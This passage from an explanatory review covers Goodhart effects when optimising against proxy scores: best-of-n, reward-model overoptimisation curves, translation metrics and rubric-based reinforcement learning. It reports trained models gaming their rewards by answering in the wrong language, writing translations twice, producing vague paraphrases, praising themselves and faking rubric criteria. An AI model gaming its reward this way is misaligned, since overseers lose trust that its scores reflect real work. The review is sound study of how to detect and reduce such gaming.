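With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this gives the factor of one half from the first model. The factor is negative, meaning selection does harm, only if c is below −a. Because a + c is the covariance between score and true value on ordinary output, a harmful measure would have shown a negative correlation during validation. A measure can look sound on ordinary output and fail under selection only if the distribution is not normal, for example because of a thick tail or a rare blind spot.

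Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe the same problem as a contest. Correct and incorrect answers each have their own range of scores, and best-of-n succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. With few drafts, the group with the higher average usually wins. With many, the group whose scores are more spread out wins, because it produces the more extreme values. If both groups are normal, correct answers score higher on average and incorrect ones vary more, the incorrect answers catch up at roughly

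n = exp[(difference in averages)² ÷ (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

For example, if the averages differ by 1.5 and the standard deviations by 0.5, the crossover comes at about 90 drafts. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.25, it comes at about 66 million. An evaluator would have to know very precisely how widely the scores of bad outputs vary to say how much selection is safe.

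Quality can therefore rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) had already listed the same four patterns. Yano and colleagues propose stopping early by fitting two normal curves to the scores and assuming that the group with the higher average is the correct one. This needs no human labels, but in the case of the missing exception, the correct group would have the lower average.

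### The curves of 2022 and what came after

The best-known measurements of this effect come from studies of *reward models*, which are trained on human comparisons to predict which of two responses people would prefer. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that these models and the metrics used to evaluate text do essentially the same job, although the two groups of researchers seldom cite each other. Results about one are therefore relevant to the other.

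Gao and colleagues needed far more judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, then optimised a language model's responses against each proxy. The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising, so someone watching only the proxy score would have seen no sign of the peak.

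They described how far optimisation had gone by d, the square root of the *KL divergence*, which measures how much the distribution of responses has moved from where it started. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 1.9 for 100 drafts and 3.2 for 60,000. The curves that fitted the gold score were

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

where α sets the early gain and β the later loss. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If the peak came at 100 drafts, the gain would disappear completely only at about five million. The decline under best-of-n is therefore slow, because d grows so slowly with n, whereas training can keep moving the system further from its starting point. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly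 predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more training data gave higher peak gold scores and smaller losses. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly beat chance. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting point as a safeguard, but it gave no benefit beyond that of stopping sooner. Gao and colleagues also calculated that retraining the proxy on fresh judgments k times during optimisation would add βd ln k to the final gold score, but they did not test this.

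They attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They did not expect adversarial failure, because the models were too weak for it, and they warned against extrapolating their curves to more capable systems. The experiment also can't reveal errors in the gold model. If that model had scored confident summaries above accurate ones, the "true" score would have risen as the summaries got worse.

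Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) partly explain the curves in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the permitted divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. More optimisation stops helping once the logarithm is the smaller of the two, and collecting more comparisons helps only slowly. Doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons can support would take about 1,000⁴, or a trillion, comparisons.

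The fall after the peak can sometimes be avoided. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on school mathematics problems rose and then fell as ordinary best-of-n used more drafts, but it kept improving with a variant that treats uncertain scores pessimistically.

### Why training turns from helpful to harmful

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked for the same rise and fall in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross, where they could calculate the true reward exactly. They trained agents on proxy rewards that differed from the true one to varying degrees. The true reward eventually dropped in 19.3% of the experiments.

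Their explanation is geometric. All the ways an agent could behave form a solid with flat faces, and each reward increases in a particular direction through it. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward are broadly similar, moving in the proxy's direction at first increases both. Then the agent reaches a face and can't go further that way. It can still raise the proxy by sliding along the face, but this may lower the true reward. As training continues, the agent meets more faces, and at each one the true reward may start to fall while the proxy keeps rising.

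Something similar could happen to a summariser. Early in training, it can raise its score without losing meaning by fixing grammar and removing repetition. Once its sentences are as fluent as they can be, it may be able to raise the score further only by cutting awkward clauses.

Karwowski and colleagues also derived a rule for when to stop training. Given an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and true rewards, the rule stops training before any true reward within that limit could fall. It prevented the drop in every experiment, but on average it gave up 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. It also requires the evaluator to know how wrong the proxy might be.

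A proxy that couldn't be exploited would make stopping rules unnecessary. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *unhackable* if no change can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. Their example of a cleaning robot with three rooms also works for clauses. Suppose the age limit, the exception and the confirmation in the email rule are worth one point each.

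- A proxy that checks only the age limit is hackable. It prefers a rewrite with just the age limit (true value 1) to one with the exception and the confirmation (true value 2).
- A proxy that checks the age limit and the exception is unhackable for single rewrites. Whenever it prefers one rewrite to another, the preferred one is worth at least as much.
- The second proxy becomes hackable if the confirmation is worth two points, because it then prefers a rewrite with only the age limit to a more valuable one with only the confirmation.

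Even with equal values, the second proxy is safe only for a fixed choice among complete rewrites. A language model produces different outputs with different probabilities. Suppose one model keeps only the age limit, and does so 60% of the time, while another keeps the age limit 50% of the time and always keeps the confirmation. The proxy gives them 0.6 and 0.5, but their true values are 0.6 and 1.5. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a system may mix its behaviours in any proportion, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all possible systems exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives them all the same value.

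A checklist that leaves out anything of value can therefore reward a change that makes the text worse. The theorem shows that such a change exists, but not that training will find it. A later summary of the paper, also called *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, acknowledges that its definition of hacking is strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition, under which hacking has occurred if the optimised system does worse on the true reward than the system it started from. An evaluator can check this by comparing texts from before and after training.

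### School tests

Measures of people's work can fail in the same way. In 1976 the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more an indicator influences social decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort what it was meant to monitor, which became known as *Campbell's law*. He thought achievement tests, for example, could be good indicators of what pupils had learned under normal teaching, but that once raising scores became the goal of teaching, the tests stopped being good indicators and the teaching suffered.

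Manheim and Garrabrant use schools to illustrate causal failure. If a teacher coaches pupils in general test-taking skills, their scores on two different tests may both rise, but each score will probably become a poorer guide to the other. If the teacher changes the grades directly, the grades no longer measure anything.

John, Caldwell and colleagues argued in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2023 that such cases share one mechanism, which they call *proxy failure*. They find it in brains, markets and the evolution of animal signals as well as in schools. In their account, whenever selection or incentives depend on an imperfect proxy, a pressure arises that tends to make the proxy a worse approximation of the goal, though the failure is often only partial.

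How much such a broad concept explains is debatable. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects to an earlier version of the four mechanisms on similar grounds. It calls "adversarial" too broad to be very useful, doubts that Goodhart's original law was about regressional failure, and considers any definition that includes it "really broad". The same objection applies to a single theory of proxy failure. In both models above, the evaluator selects on an imperfect proxy that becomes a worse guide among the highest scores, but the evaluator should keep selecting in the first model and stop in the second. Someone choosing a measure needs to know which situation they are in, and the general theory doesn't settle that.

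### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers think about proxies more strictly. Trials that measure deaths or strokes take years, so they often substitute a *surrogate endpoint*, such as blood pressure or tumour size, for the outcome that matters to patients.

Doctors once treated irregular heartbeats in this way. Heart attack survivors were more likely to die suddenly if they had frequent extra beats, and certain drugs suppressed those beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect the drugs to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) compared two of them, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo. It enrolled only patients in whom a drug had already suppressed the extra beats, so the treatment had succeeded on the surrogate before the comparison began. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the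 placebo.

The extra beats did predict death in patients who were not taking these drugs. But the drugs apparently also caused dangerous rhythms, and the count of extra beats did not reflect that risk.

The statistician Ross Prentice published a criterion in 1989 that makes the problem precise. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. For S to be a valid surrogate, it must predict T, and it must also capture the whole effect of the treatment:

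P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

In words, once we know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment they received should not improve our prediction of their outcome. The drugs in CAST failed this test because, among patients whose extra beats had been suppressed, those who kept taking the drug were more likely to die. Most validation studies of text measures report the correlation between S and T, which covers only the first half of the criterion.

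For transformed text, S is the score, T is whether the meaning survived, and Z is what someone did to raise the score. An evaluator can test whether T still depends on Z among texts with the same S by taking equally scored texts from a summariser before and after it was trained to raise the score, and having people check which ones kept the required content. If the trained summariser's texts have lost more, the same score is now weaker evidence that the meaning survived.

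Best-of-n passes this test automatically, because choosing a draft by its score can't change what can be inferred from that score. It can still pick bad drafts, as it does when the highest-scoring drafts leave out the exception, so the evaluator has to check what the highest scores mean. Training can change what every score means, including ordinary ones, because it changes how the texts get their scores.

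A surrogate measure that works for one drug may fail for another that acts on the body differently, and the same is true of measures of text. A similarity score might track meaning well when developers train one summariser to be brief but fail when they train another to be readable, because the second summariser can raise its score by leaving out different information.

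## What happened when systems were optimised for a score

Machine translation offers some of the clearest evidence of what happens when a measure is used for selection or training. Researchers have used translation metrics to choose between translations and to train translation systems, and in several studies people then rated the results. Most of these metrics need a human reference translation, but *quality estimation* metrics score a translation using only the source text.

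### Choosing the translation closest to the others

A translation system can produce many versions of the same sentence. *Minimum Bayes risk decoding* uses a metric to choose one of them without needing a human translation:

1. The system produces n candidate translations.
2. The metric compares each candidate with all the others, treating each of those in turn as if it were the reference.
3. The system outputs the candidate with the highest average score.

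If u is the metric and h₁ to hₙ are the candidates, the average for a candidate c is

[u(c, h₁) + u(c, h₂) + … + u(c, hₙ)] ÷ n

In statistics, the Bayes risk of a choice is its expected loss. Here the loss is the metric's distance between the candidate and the other translations the system rates as plausible. With 100 candidates, the method needs about 10,000 comparisons.

The method works best when different candidates contain different mistakes. Suppose a system translates the email rule five times, and four versions say "30 days" while one says "90 days". If the metric penalises wrong numbers heavily, the "90 days" version scores badly against the other four and is not chosen. If the metric hardly responds to numbers, that version can still be chosen if the rest of its wording is closest to the others. The method also favours any mistake that most of the versions share.

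Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, used the method to look for flaws in COMET, a metric trained to predict people's ratings of translations. They generated 100 candidate translations for each of about 2,000 news sentences, half from German into English and half from English into German. One German sentence said that a musician named Green left a band in 1970, but the translation selected using COMET gave the year as 1980.

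When BLEU chose the translations, 4.4% of numbers were wrong, compared with 4.6% for a metric based on shared characters and words, 7.2% for one version of COMET and 16.6% for a newer one. These figures come from checking every number that seemed not to match the source and excluding harmless differences such as "15" and "fifteen". COMET also chose more translations with misspelt or altered names.

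A 2021 competition between metrics had given little sign of this problem, because COMET usually scored a correct human translation above a copy with the numbers swapped. But the two texts in that test differed only in their numbers. Among 100 real candidates, the one with the wrong number may also have the best wording, and it will get the highest score if COMET deducts less for the number than for the other candidates' weaker wording. Ordinary translations also contain fewer wrong numbers than a large random sample of candidates does, so the flaw matters less when COMET scores ordinary output.

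### Higher scores that people did not confirm

A simpler method is best-of-n selection. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) describes a test with 200 candidates per sentence, scored by COMET-QE, the quality estimation version of COMET. People rated the highest-scoring translations from 1 to 5, along with the same systems' normal output.

| Translation system | COMET, normal | COMET, selected | People, normal | People, selected |
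|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, large | 0.580 | 0.601 | 4.28 | 4.19 |
| English to Russian, large | 0.536 | 0.621 | 3.62 | 3.25 |
| English to German, small | 0.303 | 0.407 | 3.68 | 3.67 |
| English to French, small | 0.481 | 0.555 | 3.92 | 3.63 |

COMET scores rose in all four cases while people's average rating fell, though in one case by only 0.01. Experts who marked individual errors in the Russian translations found 80 critical errors after selection, compared with 49 before.

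Because COMET and COMET-QE are closely related, a different metric might give a fairer evaluation. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) tested this possibility. They had Gemini 1.0 Pro produce 128 candidate translations per sentence and used various metrics to choose among them. Raters then marked errors in the chosen translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. For comparison, they also marked errors in the model's *greedy* translations, which it produces by always choosing the most likely next token.

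Choosing translations with a single metric did not generally improve on the greedy ones, and in four combinations of metric and language pair the results were significantly worse. Scores on other metrics of the same general kind still rose. Choosing with MetricX-QE, a quality estimation metric, raised the average score from XCOMET-XXL, which a different team had built, from 82.3 to 84.4. Raters considered those translations worse than the greedy ones.

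One Chinese sentence reports that a customer asked whether an order had been sent, and the seller replied that it hadn't but could go out that afternoon. The translation selected using MetricX and XCOMET-XXL is fluent but wrongly says that the sellers "don't have it in stock yet". Across Chinese product reviews, selecting translations with MetricX reduced the average penalty for poor fluency from 0.51 to 0.22 points per passage but raised the average penalty for inaccuracy from 1.23 to 2.36.

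### When the same metric chooses and evaluates

*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *metric interference* for the problem that arises when developers use the same metric, or related ones, to build and evaluate a system. In its English-to-Chinese tests, using COMET to choose among 20 candidate translations raised the COMET score from 87.22 to 88.38 but lowered chrF, a score based on shared characters, from 43.23 to 39.75. Choosing with BLEURT, another learned metric, raised the BLEURT score from 72.89 to 74.33 and slightly lowered COMET.

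Model judges behave the same way. Pombal and colleagues used two, Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, to choose translations from Chinese into English. Higher is better in every column.

| Translations chosen by | chrF | COMET | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one (greedy) | 49.80 | 81.58 | 3.54 | −6.07 |
| COMET | 48.87 | 82.32 | 3.58 | −5.83 |
| Prometheus 2 | 46.99 | 80.78 | 4.06 | −5.99 |
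| InstructScore | 47.24 | 81.00 | 3.66 | −4.86 |

COMET and each judge gave their highest scores to the translations they were used to choose. Each judge also scored the other's choices a little above the greedy translations, although those choices had lower COMET and chrF scores. A developer who chose translations with one judge and checked them with the other would therefore have seen an improvement that neither COMET nor chrF showed. Nobody rated these translations by hand, so the table can't show which scores were right.

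The distortion is easier to see in individual sentences. Pombal and colleagues first compared translations from a large model and a smaller one, without using COMET to choose the output. COMET and chrF scores mostly changed in the same direction. They then compared the smaller model's greedy translations with those chosen using COMET. In this comparison, sentences whose chrF score had not changed gained almost two COMET points on average. According to an earlier study of how metric scores relate to human preferences, a gain that large between two ordinary systems would mean that people preferred the higher-scoring one about 95% of the time. That relationship no longer holds when COMET is used to choose the translations.

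Interference is weaker when a metric affects the system less directly. Pombal and colleagues also trained a small model on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million, using different metrics to pick the pairs. On each of the three metrics, the model trained on that metric's selection scored highest. But selecting with one of them, CometKiwi, improved every score over random selection, including BLEU, which rose from 21.70 to 26.16. So the filtering probably helped, even though the scores can't be used to tell which filter was best.

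### When people preferred the chosen translations

Selection by a metric can also produce translations that people prefer. Kovacs and colleagues cite three studies from 2022 and 2023 in which people preferred translations chosen by a single metric to greedy ones. They suggest that the older systems in those studies had more room to improve in fluency, which metrics reward. Gemini's greedy translations were already fluent, so they had less to gain, and the loss of accuracy mattered more.

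The ratings in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* fit this explanation. Minimum Bayes risk decoding with COMET significantly raised the ratings of both small systems, from 3.68 to 3.79 for German and from 3.92 to 4.05 for French. The ratings of the large systems hardly changed.

The most successful method in that study ranked candidates by a weighted total of four quality estimation scores and the translation model's probability for the sentence, with weights tuned to raise COMET on separate data. It then used minimum Bayes risk decoding to choose among the best candidates. For Russian, people's ratings rose from 3.62 to 3.72, and a score based on the experts' error counts rose from 79.78 to 86.78. BLEU fell slightly, from 23.86 to 23.21, so a small drop in shared words doesn't show that translations have got worse.

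Kovacs and colleagues also had success combining metrics. They ranked the 128 candidates by each metric and chose the one with the best average rank. Their best combination mixed learned metrics with counts of shared words and characters. Raters found its translations significantly better than the greedy ones overall (p < 0.001), and it came first for five of the six language pairs. For the seller's reply, two of the metrics penalised the false claim about stock, and the combination selected an accurate translation.

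Adding a metric, like adding a second judge, helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the other metrics' errors. Only one person marked each translation, so the raters' verdict on the combination is less certain than the p-value suggests.

### Training a translator on a metric

Reinforcement learning changes what a system tends to produce, whereas selection only chooses from what it already produces. The system (called the *policy*) writes several outputs for each prompt, receives a score (the *reward*) for each, and becomes more likely to write outputs like the high-scoring ones. A rare kind of output that the metric scores too highly can therefore become the usual one.

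In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained LLaMAX3-8B, an open model that covers about 100 languages, to translate better into languages with few human translations. They used MetricX as a quality estimation reward, with no check on which language the output was in. The model learned to exploit this, and the share of its translations in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%.

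Translations into the wrong language could score highly because the metrics measure meaning across languages. In one example, a Korean translation of an English sentence scored 97.9 out of 100 on the metric xCOMET, although the target language was Chinese. In preliminary tests, a much smaller model learned to exploit another flaw by writing every translation twice. MetricX can score a translation with or without a reference, and it treated the second copy as a perfectly matching reference. The larger models did not do this.

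Liu and colleagues repaired the reward in two steps. They first gave any output in the wrong language the lowest possible score. They then added a *word alignment* score, which matches words by their vectors, much as BERTScore does. Unmatched words in either text lower the score, so it penalises both additions and omissions.

| Reward used in training | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | BLEU | xCOMET |
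|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.67% | 83 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX | 92.43% | 40 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.44% | 65 | 18.11 | 70.25 |

The BLEU column uses a version that counts pieces of words. Both quality columns cover translations from seven languages into many others. In the xCOMET column, any translation in the wrong language gets the lowest score. Human translations of the same texts averaged 62 tokens.

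With only the language check, the policy added content that was not in the source. BLEU was lower than before training, but xCOMET was at its highest, so someone evaluating the repair with xCOMET alone would have kept this version. Adding word alignment brought the translations close to the length of the human ones and raised BLEU by almost six points, while xCOMET fell slightly.

The alignment score was also flawed because words copied from the source align perfectly with themselves. Liu and colleagues therefore removed any passages in the wrong language before calculating it. Raising the score's weight from 0 to 20 improved BLEU from 12.88 to 19.71 on their validation set, but at a weight of 25, BLEU fell to 16.66.

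People compared the repaired system with the original model for two language pairs. From Azerbaijani into Portuguese, they preferred the repaired system's translation in 42% of cases and the original's in 24%. From English into Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%. The rest were ties. This is good evidence that the training helped overall, but people did not rate the intermediate versions, so the evidence for each part of the repair comes from automatic scores. Word alignment would probably miss many small changes of meaning. It should detect that a translation of the email rule left out "except those from clients", but it could easily align a word for "must" with "may".

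In *Translation with Thought*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) observed a similar failure when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 20,000 sentences from ten kinds of text. When COMET or CometKiwi was the only reward, the reward rose while BLEU fell rapidly. The model had learned to write vague paraphrases or copy words from the source, and the learned metrics scored both highly.

They fixed this by adding BLEU to COMET in the reward. A vague paraphrase then scores lower because it doesn't use the reference's words, while COMET still rewards reasonable alternatives. With this reward, BLEU, COMET and CometKiwi all improved during training. The full system first learned from examples of reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 had generated and GPT-4o had rewritten. Its average across the three metrics was 62.47 before reinforcement learning and 64.77 after.

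But two of those three metrics were now in the reward, and the third is a close relative of COMET, so the average is no longer an independent check. The 14-billion-parameter version averaged 66.62 on familiar kinds of text, above DeepSeek-R1 at 65.40 and DeepSeek-V3 at 66.23. But when three professional translators compared outputs for 100 Chinese and English sentences, they preferred R1's translation 47% of the time and the trained system's 41%. They preferred V3's by a wider margin, 40.5% to 27.5%. The sample was small, and the gap with R1 could be chance, but the translators' preferences didn't support the metrics' ranking. Nobody compared translations from before and after the change in reward, so we don't know how much meaning the repair restored.

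### Training on rubric scores

In *rubric-based reinforcement learning*, each prompt has its own rubric, and the policy trains on the total score from a model judge. The two main experiments on how policies game this reward, both from 2026, trained models to answer open-ended questions or follow instructions. Neither involved transforming a text, so we can't use their error rates to estimate how often a summariser would fail. They are relevant because judges of summaries and translations also decide whether a text meets written criteria.

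Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, 19,800 science prompts. Either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) graded the responses during training. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded responses with the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

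On responses from before training, GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. During training, the scores it gave rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. To see what the policy was learning, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated, every 25 steps, the share of criteria newly accepted by the training judge that all three panel members rejected.

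| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the apparent new successes were false in the panel's unanimous judgement. The true share may be higher, because a single vote in favour was enough to keep a criterion from being counted as false. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise.

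The researchers used GPT-5.4 to describe why the judge had gone wrong in each of 53,447 cases, then grouped the descriptions into three types. The last column shows what each type of error might look like for the email rule.

| Why the judge wrongly accepted a criterion | Share | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| The response met only part of it | 36.0% | The criterion requires the age limit and the client exception, and the summary has only the age limit |
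| The judge filled in something unstated | 34.6% | The criterion requires the user's confirmation, and the judge infers it from "may delete" |
| The response was related but not specific enough | 29.4% | The criterion requires an exemption for clients' messages, and the summary merely mentions clients |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and changed little during training. An evaluator of transformed text can reduce the first type by splitting compound criteria so that the age limit and the exception get separate verdicts.

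Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known flaw to the reward rather than looking for natural ones. They trained Qwen3-4B with Qwen3.5-27B as the judge, and added 0.5 to the reward whenever a response had an irrelevant feature, such as certain words, a blessing or self-praise. They used the score without this bonus as the clean measure. Because the same judge produced both scores, the experiment shows how a policy responds to a known flaw, but not how a stronger judge would have scored the responses.

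The policy exploited the flaw in six of eight runs, and in those runs the reward kept climbing while the clean score fell or levelled off. The original model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. A model trained without a planted flaw scored 47.4, and the model that had learned to praise itself scored 36.1.

How soon a policy began to exploit a flaw seemed to depend on whether the rewarded feature was already more common in good responses. When the task was to follow instructions, the policy began to exploit the bonus for certain words at about step 116 and the bonus for self-praise at about step 478. Early in training, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful responses, while self-praise was less common in them. This pattern comes from only six runs, so it is suggestive at best. If it also holds for summaries, a judge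 that scores short texts too highly may be especially risky, because good summaries are usually short and the policy will already be moving towards shorter ones.

### How well the remedies worked

Combining metrics is the best-supported remedy for selection problems, because human raters preferred the results. Repairing the metric has worked less well. Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET on additional artificial examples to make it more sensitive to numbers and names. For German into English, the match between numbers in the source and the chosen translation rose from 90.3% to 92.7%. The same translation system achieved 95.9% with an ordinary search for the most probable translation. The match for names also improved but remained below that of the ordinary search.

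Another approach corrects the scores rather than the translations. Pombal and colleagues trained a program to predict a metric's score from the scores of many other metrics, using systems that the metric had not influenced. They then used the program's predictions in place of the metric's scores for systems it had influenced. For most language pairs, the corrected scores ranked systems and individual translations more like human judges did than the original scores. This could help compare two summarisers after one of them has trained on the metric, but it can't reveal that a summary has dropped an exception if none of the metrics detect the omission.

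Among fixes made during training, the one by Liu and colleagues had the largest measured effect, turning a collapse in BLEU into a gain of 2.4 points over the original model. The reward had failed in an obvious way that they could write a check for. Their training also penalised moving far from the original model, but this did not stop the policy from switching languages when MetricX was the only reward. Adding BLEU, as Ye and colleagues did, requires a reference for every source. It can discourage vague wording without protecting the difference between "may" and "must", which hardly affects BLEU.

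In rubric training, a stronger judge reduced false successes much more than any other remedy with a comparable measurement. The medical policy trained with the strong judge also had a better final result on HealthBench, scoring 0.316 out of 1 at the end of training, when it was still improving. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

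Stopping at step 200 would have avoided that loss, but the weak judge gave no sign of the peak, since its own scores kept rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that did not need the panel. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in view, then compared the probability it assigned to each response with and without the rubric in the prompt:

gap = average of (log probability without rubric − log probability with rubric)

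The gap is usually negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same text without the rubric as it would with the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. An evaluator could use the gap to decide when to stop training, but it doesn't show which criteria the policy has learned to fake. Training with a better judge also brought further gains that stopping early can't achieve.

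The evidence for repairing the rubric is weaker. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding penalties for undesirable content and updating the criteria as training reveals new failures, but they did not test either. Quinn and colleagues tested revised rubrics and found no clear improvement, but they used the rubrics only for judging, not for training.

### A stronger judge is also a proxy

Even with the strong judge, training may have made the responses worse. When the panel used the rubrics to compare medical responses from before and after training, it preferred the trained model's response for 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same three models preferred the original model's response for 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's responses improved by 1.07 for completeness but worsened by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

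Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to how the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that rewarded a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was on criteria that penalised errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of content-rewarding criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of error-penalising criteria they met fell slightly. The responses also became longer and made more false claims. The researchers did not train a policy on rubrics with a different balance, so their explanation is plausible but unproven.

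A rubric that only lists what a summary must keep has the same weakness, because a summariser can satisfy it by copying more of the source or adding claims. Unsupported claims are easier to catch in transformed text, though, because the judge can check each statement against the source. A single criterion can require that everything in a summary follow from its source, whereas nobody can list every false statement that a medical answer might contain.

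The panel's two verdicts conflict, and no humans rated the same responses, so it is unclear which verdict is closer to the truth. Without a rubric, the panel may have given too much weight to brevity. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its members with medical and science experts and found that they agreed with the experts about as much as the experts agreed with one another. That supports using the panel as a reference, but GPT-4o-mini had also agreed with the panel on most criteria before the policy began to train on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts.

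## Building a check that can reveal drift

Suppose a company has 10,000 written instructions for AI assistants, all much like the email rule, and a language model has rewritten them in plainer English. The assistants will act on the new versions, so the company needs to know how many have changed in meaning. It could check them in seven steps:

1. List what must survive in each instruction and mark what is critical.
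2. Choose two measures that fail in different ways.
3. Test both on planted edits and on harmless rewordings.
4. Keep one of the measures out of all selection and training.
5. Have people audit a random sample and a sample of the highest scorers.
6. Decide, using a rule set in advance.
7. Claim only what the results support.

The company and its figures are imaginary, but the studies behind each step are real.

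### The list

The email rule has four critical items: the permission, the 30-day limit, the exception for clients and the user's confirmation. An assistant that followed a version missing any one of them could delete a message it should have kept. If the rule also gave a reason, such as saving storage, that would be listed as non-critical. The list for every instruction also includes a check that the rewrite adds nothing that doesn't follow from the source.

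Writing 10,000 lists by hand is impractical, so a language model drafts them and people correct the ones used in testing and auditing. For a few dozen instructions, people should write the list before they see the model's version, because they can easily overlook an item that the draft left out.

Salle and colleagues used a list like this to check summaries of coding sessions. Their judge received the summary and the constraints but not the original conversation, so it couldn't use the source to fill gaps in the summary. For each constraint, it had to compare the relevant part of the summary with the requirement before giving a verdict. A constraint counted as preserved if an agent could recover its substance from the summary, whatever the wording. A judge also needs the source to find additions, so the company should check for those in a separate call.

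### Two measures that fail differently

The company's first measure is a field comparison. A model extracts the action, permission, limit, exception and condition from each text separately, and a script compares the results. The script won't match "30" with "90" however smooth the prose is, but it misses anything that has no field. The second measure is a model judge that checks each item on the list and then looks for additions. It covers the whole text, but it may accept a change that reads well.

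Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, wrote programs that compare documents field by field for 52 types of document. Their recipe program extracts ingredients, quantities and steps, so changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, while rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg has no effect. General similarity measures, including a score from GPT-5.4, explained at most 25% of the variation in these programs' scores, so comparing fields can add information that a general-purpose judge doesn't supply.

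The rewriter produces eight drafts of each instruction, and the company's field-comparison script keeps the one with the most matching fields, choosing the shortest if there is a tie. The judge is the held-out measure, so nobody uses its verdicts to choose drafts, adjust the rewriter's prompt or train the rewriter.

### Planted edits and harmless rewordings

To learn how often each measure is wrong, the company prepares 600 test texts, each from a different instruction. Half are texts that a model has reworded and that also contain a planted edit, such as a changed number, a missing exception or a permission turned into a duty. The other half are faithful rewordings that people have checked. The faithful rewordings should resemble the rewriter's normal output and not be near-copies of the instructions, as Kaliutau recommends for future tests.

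Variety matters as much as the number of texts. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) tested whether an AI agent's memory keeps a qualifier such as "unconfirmed" more often when a note stores it in a labelled field instead of in brackets. With ten notes about office work, the labelled field's advantage was 3.7 percentage points on each of two models, which could have been chance. With sixty notes from seven areas, it was 15.8 points on one model and 15.3 on the other. One family of models had also seemed to show no effect in the smaller test, but it did show one in the larger test.

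Kwon also found a bug in the scoring program. When a stored note contained two qualifiers, the judge's reply broke the expected format, and the program recorded that neither had survived. The bug affected only 6% of trials, but those were the clearest successes, and fixing it cut the measured advantage from 9.3 points to 4.0. The company should therefore store the judge's raw replies and count unreadable ones separately from failures.

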